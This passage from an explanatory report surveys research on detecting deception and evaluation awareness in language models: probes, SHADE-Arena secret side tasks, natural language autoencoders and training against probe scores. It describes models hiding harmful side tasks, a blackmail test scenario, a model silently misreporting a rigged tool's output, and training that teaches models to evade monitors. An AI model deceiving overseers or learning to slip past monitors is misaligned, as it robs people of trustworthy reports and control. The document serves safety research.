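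The results look much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, partly because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The new probes are also better at ranking, since the Apollo probe's AUROC on those models was 0.75. But asking the model the follow-up question and comparing its probabilities for the possible replies gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The question may have contributed more than the probe on these models.

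Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on false answers that no researcher had trained into the models. They asked models developed in China each of 90 politically sensitive questions many times. The probes distinguished truthful answers from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This test was easier than real use because the researchers dropped all answers that the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not rate as clearly true or clearly false. The probes may also have responded to official phrasing in the false answers.

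The team tested agents with SHADE-Arena, which gives a model an ordinary task and sometimes a secret second one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe flagged a larger share of the largest Qwen model's harmful steps than a monitor using Kimi K3 did, by at least 25 percentage points.

The comparison favours the probes somewhat. The text monitors could not read the agent's system prompt, whereas the probes read activations that could contain information from it. Claude Opus 5.5 and some other commercial models did worse as monitors because their providers blocked many requests. The team also chose each threshold on the test data. A 1% rate per step adds up over a long session. On another test with long sessions, the team had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, and an operator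 might not know to ask that.

A perfect detector of known falsehoods would still miss a model that believes something dangerous. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes caught 96% to 100% of cases of deliberate lying but missed a model trained to believe its own claims.

### Probes for tests and probes for test formats

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will also understate how often the model lies in normal use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect when a model recognises a test, but these probes have a similar labelling problem.

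Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that test questions often have a fixed layout, such as four answer options, while users write freely. A probe trained to tell test questions from users' messages might learn only the layout. To check this, Devbunova had a language model rewrite users' requests as test questions, and used lines from a dialogue test as test material that reads like conversation. The table shows how often two probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified each group as a test.

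| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Users' requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the format. Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone while keeping the layout had almost no effect, so formality alone did not explain the result.

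The second probe is clearly better, but it too may not detect what the model believes. Its test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. Neither probe classified any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench as tests, although these are well-known benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests. Classification rates alone can't show whether the model didn't recognise the prompts as tests or the probes had learned something narrower.

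### Descriptions of activations in words

Natural language autoencoders give researchers a way to look for a concept without first choosing labels for it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they built them at Anthropic. One copy of the model receives the activations h from a single token and writes a description z. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations as ĥ. Training reduces

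‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A description can reduce this error only if it contains information about the activations. Before this training, the team taught both copies with summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the descriptions were nonsense. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the engineer. In the paper's transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

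To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the descriptions for those tokens for signs that the responding model thought it was being tested. They counted a transcript if at least one description showed such a sign. In ten of the 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in words. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees' everyday programming, they counted two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

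The model's actual belief can't be observed, so the team tested whether the measurement changed when the belief should. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it the same in all 11 evaluations they tried, though several of the differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measurement, and steering away from it lowered the measurement, in all six evaluations where they tried this.

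The steering result is weaker evidence than the realism result. If researchers add the concept of testing to the activations, a good description should mention testing, whatever the model believed beforehand. In the realism result, the researchers changed only the text, but a realistic rewrite also removes the usual format of a test. For example, the grader counted a description containing "consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, because it referred to SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. Recognising a familiar format is some evidence that a model suspects a test, but a model can recognise the format without suspecting one.

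This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented being tested without saying so. It doesn't show how strongly the model believed it was being tested, or that it declined to blackmail anyone because of this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their percentages are useful only for comparisons. Their rule counts awareness if it appears at any one of 50 tokens, which is an arbitrary threshold, and in the blackmail test as a whole it found less awareness than the model expressed in words. The subtitle of Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which suggests a more exact translation than the paper claims.

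The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a Korean historical source that the text never mentioned. The team therefore trusts general themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

Another example shows why the word "deception" in a description shouldn't trigger an action by itself. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy, which gave the user a misleading impression of what the tool had returned. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers think the model had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive.

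The method also takes too much compute for routine monitoring. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would require generating about 500,000 tokens. It is more useful for investigating what a lightweight probe has detected, or for suggesting concepts to build probes for.

### Training a model on its own probe scores

Detection can fail when users or a training process optimise against a probe. Developers could cause this themselves by penalising the model during training whenever a deception probe gives its answer a high score. The model can avoid the penalty either by lying less or by lying in ways the probe doesn't detect, and the training signal rewards both equally.

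In the invented example below, a probe catches 90% of lies before training, and training then reduces the number of correct alarms by 90%.

| Per 100,000 answers | Before training | After, if the model lies less | After, if its lies are harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lies the probe catches | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Lies the probe misses | 100 | 10 | 910 |

The number of alarms falls from 900 to 90 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at alarms could not tell whether the model had become more honest or the probe now missed nearly all of its lies. The probe might have been a good check before training, but after training its score would not be independent evidence.

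Smith and colleagues describe a similar result with a monitor that read text. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarded it when the final decisions favoured certain nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, so the discrimination continued without the wording the monitor could recognise. Smith and colleagues think the model probably learned this as a habit, without planning to deceive. Training can therefore make a monitor less reliable even if the model never intends to evade it.

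Still, there is a good case for training on probe scores. An alarm helps only after the model has lied, while successful training would prevent the lie. Without probes, a reward based on whether an answer convinces a rater also rewards convincing lies, some of which a probe may detect. The title of a 2025 study by Cundy and Gleave gives both possible outcomes of training with a probe: *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*.

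A developer who wants to train this way needs a check that isn't used in the training. A second probe trained on the same examples might not be enough, because changes that defeat one could defeat the other. It would be better to test on models whose lies are already known. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors under this kind of training, but they propose contests in which one team trains models to lie against a detector and another tries to catch them. The catch rate would show how useful the detector remains.

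Developers also have to keep the check out of smaller decisions, such as choosing which version of a model to release. For reward hacking, Goodfire suggests using flags to find and repair faulty tasks, which creates less pressure to evade the probe than penalising every high score. But if a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, the choice favours versions whose lies the probe misses, even if the probe's scores were never used in training.
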